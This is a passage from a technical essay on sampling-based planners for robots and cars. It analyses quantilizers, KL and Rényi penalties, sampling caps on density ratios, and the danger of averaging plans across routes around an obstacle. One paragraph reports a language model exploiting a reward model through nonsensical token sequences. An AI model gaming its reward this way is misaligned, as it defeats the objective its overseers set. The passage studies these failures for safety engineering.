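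MPPI's cost S is usually a sum of nonnegative terms, so the reward −S is bounded above and can't have the heavy upper tail in the first row of the table. Kwa and colleagues mention a bounded reward as one way to prevent the failure. The hidden cost may still have a heavy tail. In that case, the effective quantile protects the operator. It is above zero whenever S has a minimum, though it may be tiny.

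Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each and had the larger one score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for adversarial inputs found no way to raise the reward much with a small KL divergence from the chat model. If the chat model were changed to write the best sequence from the search 1% of the time, the average reward would rise by less than 0.03, but the KL divergence would be 13.35 nats because the original model would almost never write that sequence. These reward models were small even in 2024, and the measurements are weak evidence about the cost function in a robot's planner.

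More recent work tests what happens when the tail is heavy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with the Rényi divergence of order α,

D_α(Q‖P) = log E_P[(Q/P)^α] / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL divergence, and as α goes to infinity, it becomes the log of the largest density ratio. In the normal example, the quantilizer's divergence is 4.5 at every order, while the tilt's is 4.5α, which is 9 at order 2 and grows without bound as α increases.

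Zhang and colleagues also derive the best rule for a fixed Rényi budget. It gives no weight to plans whose cost S is above some threshold t, and weights the rest in proportion to (t − S)^(1/(α−1)). At order α = 2, the weight rises linearly as the cost falls. At very high orders, the exponent approaches zero, so all plans below the threshold get the same weight and the rule becomes a quantilizer, which is at the opposite end of this family from exponential weighting.

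Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on the scores of a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger reward model that they did not use in training. Because the small model's scores had light tails, they raised the scores to the power 6, 8 or 10, which preserves their order but stretches the extremes. This change would not affect a quantilizer, which uses only the order. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as training went on, whereas with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared without artificial stretching when the language model learned to exploit a reward model through nonsensical token sequences.

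This is decent evidence that penalizing high ratios helps, but some of the stability at higher orders may come simply from a stronger penalty. The penalty's coefficient was 1 at every order, and for any given policy the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises.

### The cap that comes from sampling

All the figures for the tilt so far are for unlimited samples. With M independent draws from the prior, the planner can select plan a only if at least one draw is a, which has probability at most M × P(a). So each plan is at most M times as likely to be selected as it is under the prior. This bound doesn't depend on λ or the weights, so it also holds for random shooting, and would hold for a planner that deliberately picked the worst plan in the batch.

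*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives the exact ratio for a planner that draws one plan from the batch according to its exponential weights. The ratio equals M times the average weight the plan would get in a batch with M − 1 fresh draws. It is close to 1 at high temperatures. As the temperature λ approaches zero, it becomes M × G^(M−1), where G is the probability that a fresh draw has a higher cost than the plan. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves this formula for the equivalent case in which the draw with the highest reward is chosen. With 1,000 draws, a plan at the edge of the lowest-cost 0.01% has a ratio of about 905, and one at the edge of the lowest-cost 1% has a ratio of 0.04.

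A bound by Aminian and colleagues brings the two caps together. They state it for the KL divergence, but each step of their proof holds for every plan separately, so it also limits the density ratio. For costs with range R, the ratio is at most

M / (1 + (M − 1) exp(−R/λ)).

With unlimited samples this is exp(R/λ), and at zero temperature it is M. For a batch of 1,000 it gives:

| λ | Cap from the range alone | Cap with 1,000 samples |
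|---|---|---|
| R/2 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| R/5 | 148 | 129 |
| R/7 | 1,097 | 523 |
| R/10 | 22,026 | 957 |
| R/20 | 485 million | 1,000 |

When λ is above roughly R/log M, here about R/7, the temperature provides most of the protection that the formula guarantees. At lower temperatures, the batch provides most of it, and lowering λ further barely changes the cap.

In the normal example at λ = s/3, the tilt selects plans more than 5s better than average 2.3% of the time. A batch of 1,000 contains such a plan only 0.029% of the time, so no choice of weights could select one more often. For plans more than 4s better than average, the batch limits the rate to 3.1%, compared with 16% under the tilt. Sampling holds both rates down. It doesn't rule out the tilt's 50% for plans beyond 3s, because the batch contains one 74% of the time. The cap of 1,000 is still looser than the quantilizer's 90, which the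 same batch could provide if the planner picked one of its 11 lowest-cost plans at random.

This protection disappears as faster computers allow larger batches. With a million samples, a batch contains a plan beyond 5s about a quarter of the time, so the planner can begin to sample the 2.3% of the tilted distribution that lies there. A team that keeps λ fixed and uses a new processor only to estimate the tilted distribution more accurately therefore also makes the planner less cautious. The larger batch includes more of the plans with extreme density ratios, most of which were missing from the old one because it was too small.

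*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also bounds the divergence of the planner's actual distribution from the ideal tilt Q. This divergence, with the average taken over Q, is at most log(1 + v/M), where v is the variance of the exponential weights under the prior divided by their squared mean. For normal costs at λ = s/3, v is about 8,100, so the bound is 2.2 nats with 1,000 samples and falls to 0.1 only at about 80,000. The quantity v also appears in Lei and colleagues' error bound for the averaged plan, where it measures how badly the prior matches the tilted distribution. A low temperature thus makes the tilt both riskier and harder to sample, and the difficulty of sampling partly hides the added risk.

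### An experiment to tell the caps apart

A simulation could show which cap is limiting the planner by assigning a falsely low cost to a small, labelled set of plans. The experimenter would fix the prior, have the planner make a single pass and draw one plan according to the weights, and measure how often it selects a labelled plan as λ and M vary separately.

The theory makes definite predictions. Suppose ordinary costs are normal, and one plan in 100,000 has a false cost 5s below the average. The approximate selection rates would be:

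| Samples M | λ = s/3 | λ = s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 0.09% |
| 100,000 | 22% | 0.09% |
| Unlimited | 27% | 0.09% |

Sampling is the binding limit where the rate rises in proportion to M, and temperature is the binding limit where the rate stays flat as M grows and changes only with λ. At λ = s, the temperature keeps the labelled plans rare with any amount of computing, but mean cost improves by only 1s. A few tens of thousands of passes per setting would separate these rates, which takes little computing in simulation.

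Published tests come close to this but do not settle it. Lei and colleagues varied λ and M separately, but they measured errors in the control and its cost, not the selection of rare plans. Aminian and colleagues varied the number of candidates and the temperature for a language model with 1 billion parameters. They tested a strong reward model and a weak one, and used another language model to judge true quality. With the weak reward model, quality fell when the number of candidates was large, and a higher temperature reduced the drop. This is consistent with a sampling cap that loosens as M grows, leaving the temperature as the main limit, but they did not record how much more likely the bad answers had become.

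## Whether executing an average of plans keeps the guarantee

The ceilings on hidden cost in the previous section apply to a planner that draws one plan from the tilted distribution Q and follows it. Standard MPPI instead executes the weighted mean of its sampled plans. This mean may not resemble any of the samples, and MPPI sends its first action to the actuators without simulating the mean plan or computing its cost.

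### Two safe routes and an unsafe average

Suppose a car has to pass an obstacle, and a plan is a single number, the car's sideways offset as it passes. Offsets between −0.4 and 0.4 cause a collision. The prior comes from recorded drivers. Half of them pass on the left at about −1 and half on the right at about +1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each side, so about one driver in 740 hits the obstacle. The cost function is 2 higher for passing on the right than for passing on the left.

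With unlimited samples, the average offset is −tanh(1/λ). The density ratios in the table apply to a plan drawn from Q.

| λ | Weight on the left route | Largest density ratio | Offset of the averaged plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 1.96 | −0.96 | passes |
| 1 | 88% | 1.76 | −0.76 | passes |
| 2 | 73% | 1.46 | −0.46 | passes narrowly |
| 3 | 66% | 1.32 | −0.32 | collides |
| 10 | 55% | 1.10 | −0.10 | collides |

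Raising λ improves the guarantee for a drawn plan, but it also keeps both routes in the average, which moves the averaged plan towards the obstacle. At λ = 10, a drawn plan would collide at most 1.10 times as often as the recorded drivers, even if the cost function left out the obstacle, while the averaged plan collides every time. A collision penalty of 1,000 wouldn't prevent this, because it would remove only the few sampled plans that collide and barely change the average.

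If the two routes cost the same, the average would be zero at every temperature. The proof by Lei and colleagues that MPPI approaches the optimum as λ falls excludes this case, because it assumes a single best plan. (With a finite batch and a very low λ, one sample gets nearly all the weight, so the car passes on whichever side that sample does.)

Replanning lessens the problem. The car executes only the first action of the averaged plan, and driving straight ahead does little harm while the obstacle is far away. As the car approaches, one route usually becomes dominant through the symmetry breaking that Kappen described. Honda warns that this can happen too slowly in a changing scene or when time is short, and that the hesitation is dangerous.

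### Which bound fails

Taylor's inequality requires a cap on how many times more likely a plan is to be executed than to be drawn from the prior. With unlimited samples, MPPI always executes the same averaged plan, however improbable plans like it are under the prior, so there is no such cap. In the example, a collision is about 740 times as likely as under the prior. The cap for a finite batch fails too, because it assumes that the executed plan is one of the M draws rather than their average. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality also gives no finite bound, since a distribution concentrated on a single plan has infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior.

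MPPI usually uses a Gaussian prior rather than a record of what drivers do. If that Gaussian were centred on driving straight ahead with a standard deviation of 1, 31% of its plans would collide. The averaged plan would then be only about three times as likely to collide as a plan from the prior, but the prior would already be so dangerous that no multiple of its risk would be reassuring.

An averaged plan can be very unlikely under the prior even when there is only one route. Suppose a plan has 20 actions with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and MPPI averages ten such plans with equal weights. The squares of the actions add up to about 20 in a sampled plan and about 2 in the average. Only about one in nine million plans drawn from the prior has a sum of 2 or less. The averaged plan's actions are much smaller than those of typical plans from the prior, which is often harmless,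 though not because of Taylor's guarantee.

For some kinds of hidden cost, the guarantee does survive averaging. A cost c is convex if the cost of an average of plans is never higher than the average of their costs:

c(Σ w_m u_m) ≤ Σ w_m c(u_m).

Here u_m is the m-th sampled plan and w_m is its weight. The right-hand side is the expected hidden cost of one plan drawn from the batch with probabilities w_m, so any upper bound on that expected cost also applies to the hidden cost of the averaged plan. Energy use that rises with the square of each action is convex, but the cost of a collision is not, because it is zero on both sides of the obstacle and high in between.

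Actuator noise can also restore part of the guarantee. Williams and colleagues assume that the actuators add Gaussian noise to each command, with the same covariance Σ as the planner's samples. The executed plan is then a draw from a Gaussian centred on Q's mean. If the prior is also Gaussian with covariance Σ, this Gaussian has the smallest KL divergence from the prior of any distribution with that mean. Its divergence is therefore no larger than Q's, so the KL ceiling for Q also applies to it. The argument fails if the designer has made Σ larger than the actual actuator noise to widen the search. Even when the argument holds, it does not bound the density ratio.

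### Why planners average anyway

A plan drawn at random still contains all the noise of the search. With the five steering plans at λ = 10, a planner that drew a new plan every round would steer at 8° in 27% of rounds and at −3° in 10%, whereas the average is 4.2°. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues write in *Smooth Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* that noisy control can make a motor's torque switch repeatedly between large positive and negative values, which wears out the actuator.

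Drawing a new plan every round wouldn't reliably avoid the obstacle either. At λ = 3 and 40 rounds per second, the car would follow a left-hand plan in about 66% of rounds and a right-hand plan in the rest. As long as those odds held, its steering would average out to nearly the mean plan's course. To benefit from Taylor's bound, the car would have to draw one plan and keep to its route until it had passed the obstacle.

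Averaging also preserves limits on individual actions if the allowed actions form a convex set, as Lei and colleagues point out. Steering angles between −30° and 30° form such a set. Because the collision-free plans in the example don't form a convex set, their average can stay within every actuator limit and still hit the obstacle.

When one route dominates, averaging does little harm. At λ = 0.5, the right-hand route has 1.8% of the weight and shifts the car by less than 0.04.

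MPPI tends to average across routes because of the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence it minimizes. KL(Q‖Gaussian) is large if the Gaussian gives very little probability to a route that Q uses, so the best centre lies between the routes. Honda explains that minimizing KL(Gaussian‖Q) instead makes the Gaussian concentrate on one route. Williams and colleagues considered this version, but its optimization problem is not convex, and they wanted to avoid gradient step sizes, which are hard to tune in real time.

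### Drawing a plan, taking the best and averaging the elites

A planner can use the same batch of sampled plans in several ways to choose what to execute. The table compares them for 1,000 independent draws from a fixed prior and a single pass.

| Executed plan | Cap on the density ratio | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, drawn by exponential weight | 1,000, or less at a high λ | Noisy control |
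| The lowest-cost plan | 1,000 | Noisy control, and λ has no effect |
| One of the 100 lowest-cost plans, at random | 10 | Noisy control |
| The plain average of those 100 plans | None | Can fall between routes |
| The weighted average of all 1,000 plans | None | Can fall between routes |

Walker and colleagues show that a planner can produce smooth control without executing an average. Their method uses exponential weights to update its sampling distribution over three iterations, then executes the best sequence it has found. It replaces random samples with precomputed ones that cover the space evenly, and it correlates the noise between time steps. In a simulated task of swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, its control was smoother than standard MPPI's. The caps in the table don't apply to this method because they assume independent random draws.

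Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, directly compared executing a sampled plan with executing the mean. They ran MPPI inside JEPA-WM, a latent world model, on Wall, a task in which an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. Without replanning, MPPI solved 0.56 of the 126 problems with a sampled plan and 0.60 with the mean. The difference is about five problems and could easily be chance. Wall is also a weak test of averaging across routes, because all successful plans must go through the same door.

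### The elite fraction as a quantile cut

CEM weights all its elites equally, so a single pass from a fixed prior is close to quantilization. Keeping 30 of 300 samples, as DINO-WM's planner does, corresponds to q = 0.1. If the planner executed one of the 30 at random, no plan would be more than ten times as likely as under the prior, however low its predicted cost. With MPPI's exponential weighting, a plan's weight would keep increasing as its predicted cost fell.

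CEM loses this property when it refits its Gaussian. Suppose half the elites pass the obstacle on each side. On average, at most about 1.4% of the elites collide, ten times the drivers' rate. But the Gaussian that best fits them is centred on the obstacle with a standard deviation of 1.02, so 30% of its draws collide. The released planners for DINO-WM and LeWM return the mean of the refitted Gaussian, according to Tian and colleagues, and in this example the mean always collides.

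When the same plan can receive different scores, the hard cut also makes CEM optimize a quantile of the outcome rather than its expected value (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013, *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*).

In the earlier gamble, plan A always costs 10, and plan B costs 0 or 30 with equal probability, for a mean of 15. If half the samples are copies of each plan and the planner scores each copy once, a quarter of the batch costs 0, half costs 10 and a quarter costs 30. With an elite fraction of 10%, all the elites are copies of B that cost 0, so CEM chooses the plan with the worse mean. Repeatedly refitting the proportions leads to B whenever the elite fraction is below one half and to A whenever it is above, because B's quantiles are 0 below the median and 30 above it, while A's are always 10.

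Goschin and colleagues propose a variant, Proportional CE, that effectively optimizes the expected value, and they report that it can improve solutions in noisy test environments. A noisy score can worsen a quantilizer's performance, but Taylor's ceiling still applies because it holds for any score. The problem of noise doesn't arise in a planner whose model always predicts the same outcome for a given plan.

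Exponential weighting is also biased towards gambles, as shown earlier. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) compares it with elite selection when returns are normally distributed. The bias of exponential weighting grows without limit as the variance rises. Under elite selection, noise moves an option's effective score towards the selection threshold but not past it. The paper tested this with one option that had a mean return of 10 and a much noisier distractor with a mean of zero. As the noise grew, exponential weighting was the quickest to settle on the distractor, while elite selection eventually chose evenly between the options.

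### Averaging within one route

Several recent planners avoid averaging across routes. *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) discards sampled trajectories that violate constraints, sorts the rest into clusters, and makes a separate CEM update in each cluster. In *Unified Generation-Refinement Planning* (2025), a generative model proposes several trajectories, and the planner runs MPPI separately around the lowest-cost ones, then executes the refined plan with the lowest cost.

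In *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization*, Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026) replace MPPI's single Gaussian with a mixture of two. They simulated a car driving at constant speed among obstacles and counted how many sampled trajectories the planner rejected as infeasible.

| Updates before each action | One Gaussian | Mixture of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.11% | 50.85% |
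| 5 | 45.65% | 46.11% |

With one update, the single Gaussian tended to keep the car heading straight for an obstacle, which wasted many samples. With five updates, the mixture no longer had an advantage. The number of rejected samples measures how efficiently the planner searches, not how often the car would crash.

A further experiment shows a benefit of the mixture that these percentages don't measure. Both planners at first favoured passing an obstacle on the right, which later turned out to be the side with the higher cost. The single Gaussian had concentrated on the right by iteration 10 and could not easily shift. The mixture had kept some weight on the left and switched to it by iteration 16.

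Averaging within one route is safer because the harmless plans on one side of an obstacle are more likely to form a convex set. But if the planner then executes the lowest-cost route, the temperature affects only the average within that route. In the first example, the car would always pass on the left, at any λ, which matters if the cost function is wrong about which route is better. To let the temperature affect the choice of route as well, the planner could draw a route with probability equal to its total weight, stay on it until the car is past the obstacle, and average only the plans that use it. At λ = 3, it would choose the left 66% of the time, and neither route would be more than 1.32 times as likely as among the recorded drivers. That cap applies only to the choice of route, so the ceiling on hidden cost within the route would still depend on convexity.

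## Gaussian noise or demonstrations as the prior

In the example of the two routes around an obstacle, the prior came from recorded drivers. It was a good prior because only one driver in 740 hit the obstacle. Most MPPI planners have no such record and use Gaussian noise instead. An upper bound on hidden cost relative to that noise is useful only if plans close to the noise are safe.

### What a Gaussian prior measures

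Zinage, Zinage and Bakolas (2024), in *Transformer-Based Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, compare Gaussian noise around zero, which they call the uncontrolled distribution, with the same noise centred on a plan u. If the base is centred on some other plan ũ, the KL divergence is

½ Σ_t (u_t − ũ_t)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u_t − ũ_t),

where the first Σ is a sum over time steps and the second is the noise covariance. With ũ at zero this is the familiar penalty on large actions, and with ũ at the last plan it is a penalty on changes. Either way it is a distance in action units, and the consequences of the actions do not appear in it.

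Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, with a cliff edge a little over half a metre to its right and an empty, level field to its left. The plan is a single steering correction, held for a second, and the prior is centred on driving straight ahead with a standard deviation of 2°. A 2° correction to the right takes the car over the edge, while a 10° correction to the left takes it into the field, where it can stop. For comparison, suppose that one recorded driver in a million goes over the edge here and one in twenty pulls into the field. The table gives the divergence that results when a planner always chooses each manoeuvre.

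| Manoeuvre | Gaussian prior (nats) | Recorded drivers (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2° right, over the edge | 0.5 | 13.8 |
| 10° left, into the field | 12.5 | 3.0 |

At λ = 10, going over the edge incurs a penalty of 5 under the Gaussian and 138 under the drivers' record. Raising λ multiplies every penalty in a column by the same factor, so no temperature makes the Gaussian penalize the fatal correction more than the harmless one. A different covariance wouldn't help either, because equal corrections to the left and right would still incur the same penalty. An engineer could move the centre of the noise to the left, but would have to know about the cliff to do so, and could then just as well include it in the cost function.

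The ceilings are no better. About 16% of the Gaussian's plans steer at least 2° to the right, so a 0.16-quantilizer over this prior could sample only from plans that go over the edge.

Some planners use even less informative noise. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) notes that MPPI in model-based reinforcement learning often starts from a zero mean and a preset maximum variance, so the samples cover the action space almost uniformly. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) shows that when the prior is exactly uniform, minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the entropy of the planner's distribution. The penalty then depends only on how concentrated the distribution is, so a distribution concentrated on the field is penalized as much as one concentrated equally tightly on the cliff.

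### Whether a quantilizer is nearly a maximizer

A well-known objection to quantilizers is based on the same weakness. Suppose the base distribution consists of random strategies, written as strings of random bits in a language that ignores any bits after a complete description. A strategy that takes n bits to describe then makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of the base distribution, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy.

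The converse also roughly holds. In a long list of random strategies, one from the best 2⁻ⁿ fraction will almost certainly appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries, so its position takes about n bits to write down. A maximizer limited to descriptions of slightly more than n bits can specify that position, so it does at least as well as the quantilizer. Up to a constant number of bits, the quantilizer is therefore a maximizer with a limit on the length of its output.

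With a random prior, a quantilizer can do something useful only if its cap on the density ratio is very high. If a robot arm needs to get 100 binary choices right to put a cup in a bowl, choosing at random succeeds about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The quantilizer then needs a q of about 10⁻³⁰, which caps the density ratio at 10³⁰, too high to protect anyone.

The argument is sound for this base, but Taylor claimed safety only relative to a base that people already trust. Suppose people operate the same arm with a joystick and succeed half the time. If its score ranks successes above failures, a 0.5-quantilizer over their attempts always succeeds. It makes no attempt more than twice as likely as before, so it applies one bit of selection instead of 100. The same theorem covers both cases, which differ only in how often the base succeeds and how often it does harm.

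*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a more powerful quantilizer is more dangerous, even with a trained generative model as the base. This is true of the ceiling on harm, which rises as q falls. Actual harm rises only if harmful plans tend to have low stated costs, which depends on the cost function and can differ from task to task.

MPPI's noise over motor commands resembles the random strategies more than the joystick record. In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a planner that was given the full reward but had no trained policy to start from. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it earned a reward of about 20, while the policy they were trying to improve earned 7,253. For this task, they list 10,000 samples and noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, on torques that range from −1 to 1. If the planner without a policy used the same narrow noise,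 the comparison exaggerates its weakness. The result still helps explain why engineers bring demonstrations into planners, usually for efficiency.

### Four uses of demonstrations

A planner usually uses demonstrations through a policy, which is a network trained to output either the demonstrator's action or a distribution over actions in each state. The planner can use this policy in four ways, which differ in what the KL term measures.

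| Use of the policy | Prior implied by the weights | Penalty for leaving the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Initial mean of the search | Gaussian around one proposed plan, or around zero control if the weights are corrected | Distance in action units from that plan, or none |
| Extra candidates | A mixture, mostly of Gaussian noise | Almost none |
| Log-likelihood term in the cost | The Gaussian multiplied by a power of the policy | Set by the coefficient of the term |
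| Distribution actually sampled | The policy | λ per nat |

In a clear example of the first use, by Zinage and colleagues, a transformer predicts a good plan and MPPI samples around it. The sample weights correct for sampling away from the base distribution, so the divergence is still measured from zero control. The transformer is trained on MPPI's earlier solutions, so nobody's judgement about safe behaviour enters at any point.

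### A policy as the starting point: PILOT

*PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) starts the search from a much more capable policy. A video model turns a written instruction into a series of images showing how the task should progress. A vision-language-action policy uses a camera image and the instruction to propose a short plan of robot actions. That plan becomes the initial mean of CEM, which uses a latent world model to search for plans that end close to the next image.

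CEM has no KL term, and the cost contains only the distance to the next image. Liu and colleagues intend the search to move away from the policy whenever the world model predicts a better result elsewhere.

The video model and the policy were both fine-tuned on 40 demonstrations, ten for each of four tasks in which a real arm picks up an object and places it in a container. The world model also learned from about five hours of unstructured play. Each method had 80 trials.

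| Method | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|
| Planning directly towards a photograph of the goal | 0% |
| Policy alone | 13.8% |
| Planning with intermediate images, without the policy | 55.0% |
| Planning with intermediate images, starting from the policy | 68.8% |

Starting the search from the policy added 11 successes in 80 trials. Eight came from a single task, placing a pencil case in a box, and a difference of this size could be partly chance. The reduction in computation is clearer in simulation. On medium-length Push-T tasks, a search that started from the policy succeeded more than 60% of the time with 8 seconds of planning per call, while one that started from generic noise reached 33% with 50 seconds. On LIBERO-10, a set of two-stage tabletop tasks, the full method succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 38% for the policy alone and 22% for the planner without the policy.

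A policy trained on ten Push-T demonstrations solved only 3.3% of the medium-length tasks by itself, yet the planner's success rate levelled off at 48% instead of 34% when it started from this policy. A policy that usually fails can therefore still be a good guide to where to search, which is how this planner uses it, although it would be a poor standard of safe behaviour.

### A policy among the candidates: SAFER

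The driving planner in *SAFER* includes a plan from a behaviour-cloned policy, one trained to copy a reinforcement-learning agent's actions, in every round of its search. Every tenth of a second, it considers plans for the next 1.6 seconds in two rounds of 135 candidates each. In each round, 128 candidates are samples around the current mean, which starts as the previous plan shifted forward. Six more are samples close to the cloned policy's plan, and the last is that plan itself. The planner scores each candidate by its predicted return minus a penalty for predicted collision risk, then averages the best 16 with exponential weights, at the equivalent of λ = 4.

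If we treat the 135 candidates as an equally weighted prior, the seven from the clone make up 5% of it. A planner that gives those seven no weight diverges from the prior by log(135/128), or 0.05 nats, while one that uses only those seven diverges by 3.0 nats. By this measure, staying with the demonstrations departs further from the prior than ignoring them does.

The paper proves a lemma called "The prior is a floor", which states that the best candidate in every round scores at least as high as the cloned plan, because the cloned plan is one of the candidates. The lemma does not cover the plan that the car follows, which is the average of the 16 best candidates. The paper notes that this average can score lower than the best candidate.

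A more serious limitation is that the floor is in the model's score J. Let J* be the true value of the same objective and e = J − J* the model's error. All that follows for the best candidate b and the cloned plan a is

J*(b) ≥ J*(a) − (e(b) − e(a)).

If the model scores the winner 10 points too high and the clone correctly, the winner can be 10 points worse than the clone in reality. Choosing the highest score also favours overrated candidates, a bias known as the optimizer's curse.

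The driving results show such a gap. The paper tested each controller on 76 simulated routes with three random seeds. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

| Controller | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Red lights run per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 0.647 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Planner without the risk penalty | 0.620 | 20.6 | 5.7 |
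| Planner with the risk penalty | 0.702 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| The same, with the model updated on its own driving | 0.768 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| The same, retrained with more data on pedestrians | 0.801 | 5.5 | 1.6 |

Without the risk penalty, the planner ran more than four times as many red lights as the clone, even though the cloned plan was available at every step. It also completed more of each route, and the two driving scores don't differ significantly. The later gains came from changing the planner's score and model, not the clone's role in the search. Every planner tested used the cloned candidates, so the ablation doesn't measure what they contribute.

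The planner's own collisions give more direct evidence about the score. In recorded collisions from the training data, the risk predictor gave a probability above one half at least 95% of the time during the last second. In the final system's evaluation, the median predicted probability stayed below 0.02 before the 68 collisions that happened while it was moving, and the predictor passed one half in only about one in twenty of them.

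Following the cloned plan would not have been safe either. In one scene with a pedestrian at the inner kerb of a bend, the cloned plan cut the corner towards the pedestrian, while the planner kept to its lane. The predictor gave the cloned plan a collision probability above one half at 315 moments. The planner executed a plan with low predicted risk at 98% of these moments, and no collision occurred within three seconds of 92% of them.

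*SAFER* also reports results on a second simulator, MetaDrive, where every search starts from the clone's current plan. The system earned the highest reward of the compared methods in ordinary traffic (53.4), but it crashed in 18.6% of episodes. Three methods that train on generated dangerous scenarios crashed in 15% to 16%.

### A policy inside the cost: Residual-MPPI

Wang and colleagues put the policy into the objective. Their aim is to adapt a trained policy to a new requirement without retraining it or knowing its original reward. The planner runs the policy through a dynamics model to get a starting plan, adds Gaussian noise to make thousands of variants, and scores each variant by

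r + ω′ log π,

summed over the plan with a discount. Here r is the reward for the new requirement, π is the probability density that the policy gives to the action, and ω′ is a coefficient. MPPI's exponential weights then produce the average as usual.

This is the only one of the three systems whose objective charges for unlikely behaviour under the policy. With the negative of the score as the cost, and ignoring the discount, MPPI minimizes

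−E[r] − ω′ E[log π] + λ KL(R‖G)

over distributions R, where G is the Gaussian. If G is so wide that it is practically flat, its KL term reduces to −λ times the entropy of R, plus a constant. When ω′ also equals λ, the last two terms combine into λ KL(R‖π), exactly the penalty for departing from the policy. For other values, the prior is π raised to the power ω′/λ and rescaled. A power below one flattens the policy, and a power near zero removes it.

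The tests do not closely match this ideal. The published algorithm keeps the correction that measures divergence from zero control, and the noise is far from flat, with standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.02. The power also varies by a factor of a thousand between tasks. The table shows the total reward, averaged over 500 episodes, on four simulated robots, each with an added requirement such as keeping one joint straight or moving sideways as well as forwards.

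| Robot | Power ω′/λ | Original policy | Planner with log π | Planner without log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.002 | 1,001 | 1,936 | 1,940 |
| Hopper | 0.02 | 7,253 | 7,363 | 7,367 |
| Swimmer | 1 | −245 | −60 | −59 |
| Ant | 2 | 6,334 | 6,847 | 6,104 |

The term makes no visible difference on the first three robots. This is expected for HalfCheetah and Hopper at such low powers. Even without the term, the planner starts from the policy's plan and searches close to it, which was evidently enough on these robots. On Ant, the planner without the term moved sideways faster but lost much more of its forward progress.

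The more striking experiment, in racing, used GT Sophy 1.0, a policy that has beaten the best human players of Gran Turismo, partly by cutting across the grass, which would be dangerous with a real car. Wang and colleagues added a heavy penalty for leaving the course. GT Sophy's laps took 117.8 seconds on average, with 93 time steps off the course. The planner's laps took 123.3 seconds, with 9 steps off the course. After its dynamics model had learned from the planner's own laps, they took 122.9 seconds, with 4 steps off the course. Without the log π term, the planner left the track at the first corner and never finished a lap.

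So a likelihood term can do something that a good starting point doesn't. This may be mostly because it gives a short-horizon planner information about consequences beyond its horizon, rather than because it makes the planner cautious. For a policy trained to maximize reward plus entropy, log π is proportional to the long-run value of an action, up to a constant that depends on the state. A variant that had the original reward but lacked log π also failed on the track, which fits this explanation. The unsafe habit in this experiment came from the policy, and the car became safer by departing from that prior on the one point that the engineers had noticed and penalized.

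### Sampling from the policy itself

The ceilings from the earlier sections apply as intended only in the fourth use, where the planner draws complete plans from the policy, weights them by exp(−S/λ) and executes one of them. The earlier cap on the density ratio, which is M for M independent draws, then applies relative to the policy. DreamSteer, a similar system described by Liu and colleagues, samples short action sequences from a frozen vision-language-action policy and ranks them with a world model and a learned value model, without refining them.

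The drawback is that the planner can choose only from the policy's samples. PILOT's policy succeeded in 13.8% of its trials on the real arm. If whole attempts were independent and the judge were perfect, 20 draws would include a success 95% of the time, under a cap of 20. If the policy always fails from some starting positions, more draws won't help there, but a search that isn't limited to the policy's samples may succeed.

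A cap also restricts good and bad departures equally. If one driver in 10,000 makes some manoeuvre, a cap of 100 keeps it below 1% of the planner's choices, whether it is a reckless overtake or a swerve to avoid a child. A very accurate imitation policy can make this worse, because if it predicts one driver's actions with near certainty, the planner has almost nothing else to choose from.

Competent drivers rarely get into trouble, so their demonstrations contain few recoveries, which is where a planner most needs examples. *SAFER* dealt with this by letting 13 half-trained agents drive badly in simulation and by scripting mistakes, such as braking late while the expert could still have stopped. The expert labelled every state with the action it would have taken. The resulting 22 million steps include more than 30,000 collisions, data that nobody can collect on public roads.

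### An imitation in place of the demonstrator

The policy in all these systems is a trained approximation of the demonstrator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this approximation undermines a KL penalty even when the demonstrator is entirely trustworthy.

Their first point is that a planner can stay close to an imitator of the drivers and still do something the drivers never would. Suppose the drivers never steer over the cliff, and an imitator trained on their records gives that action a probability of one in a thousand because it has too little data to rule it out. The divergence of the drivers from the imitator is 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training measure. A planner that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and goes over the edge once in a thousand decisions. Its divergence from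 the drivers is infinite. A cap on the density ratio has the same flaw, since a cap of 100 relative to this imitator allows the fatal action up to 10% of the time.

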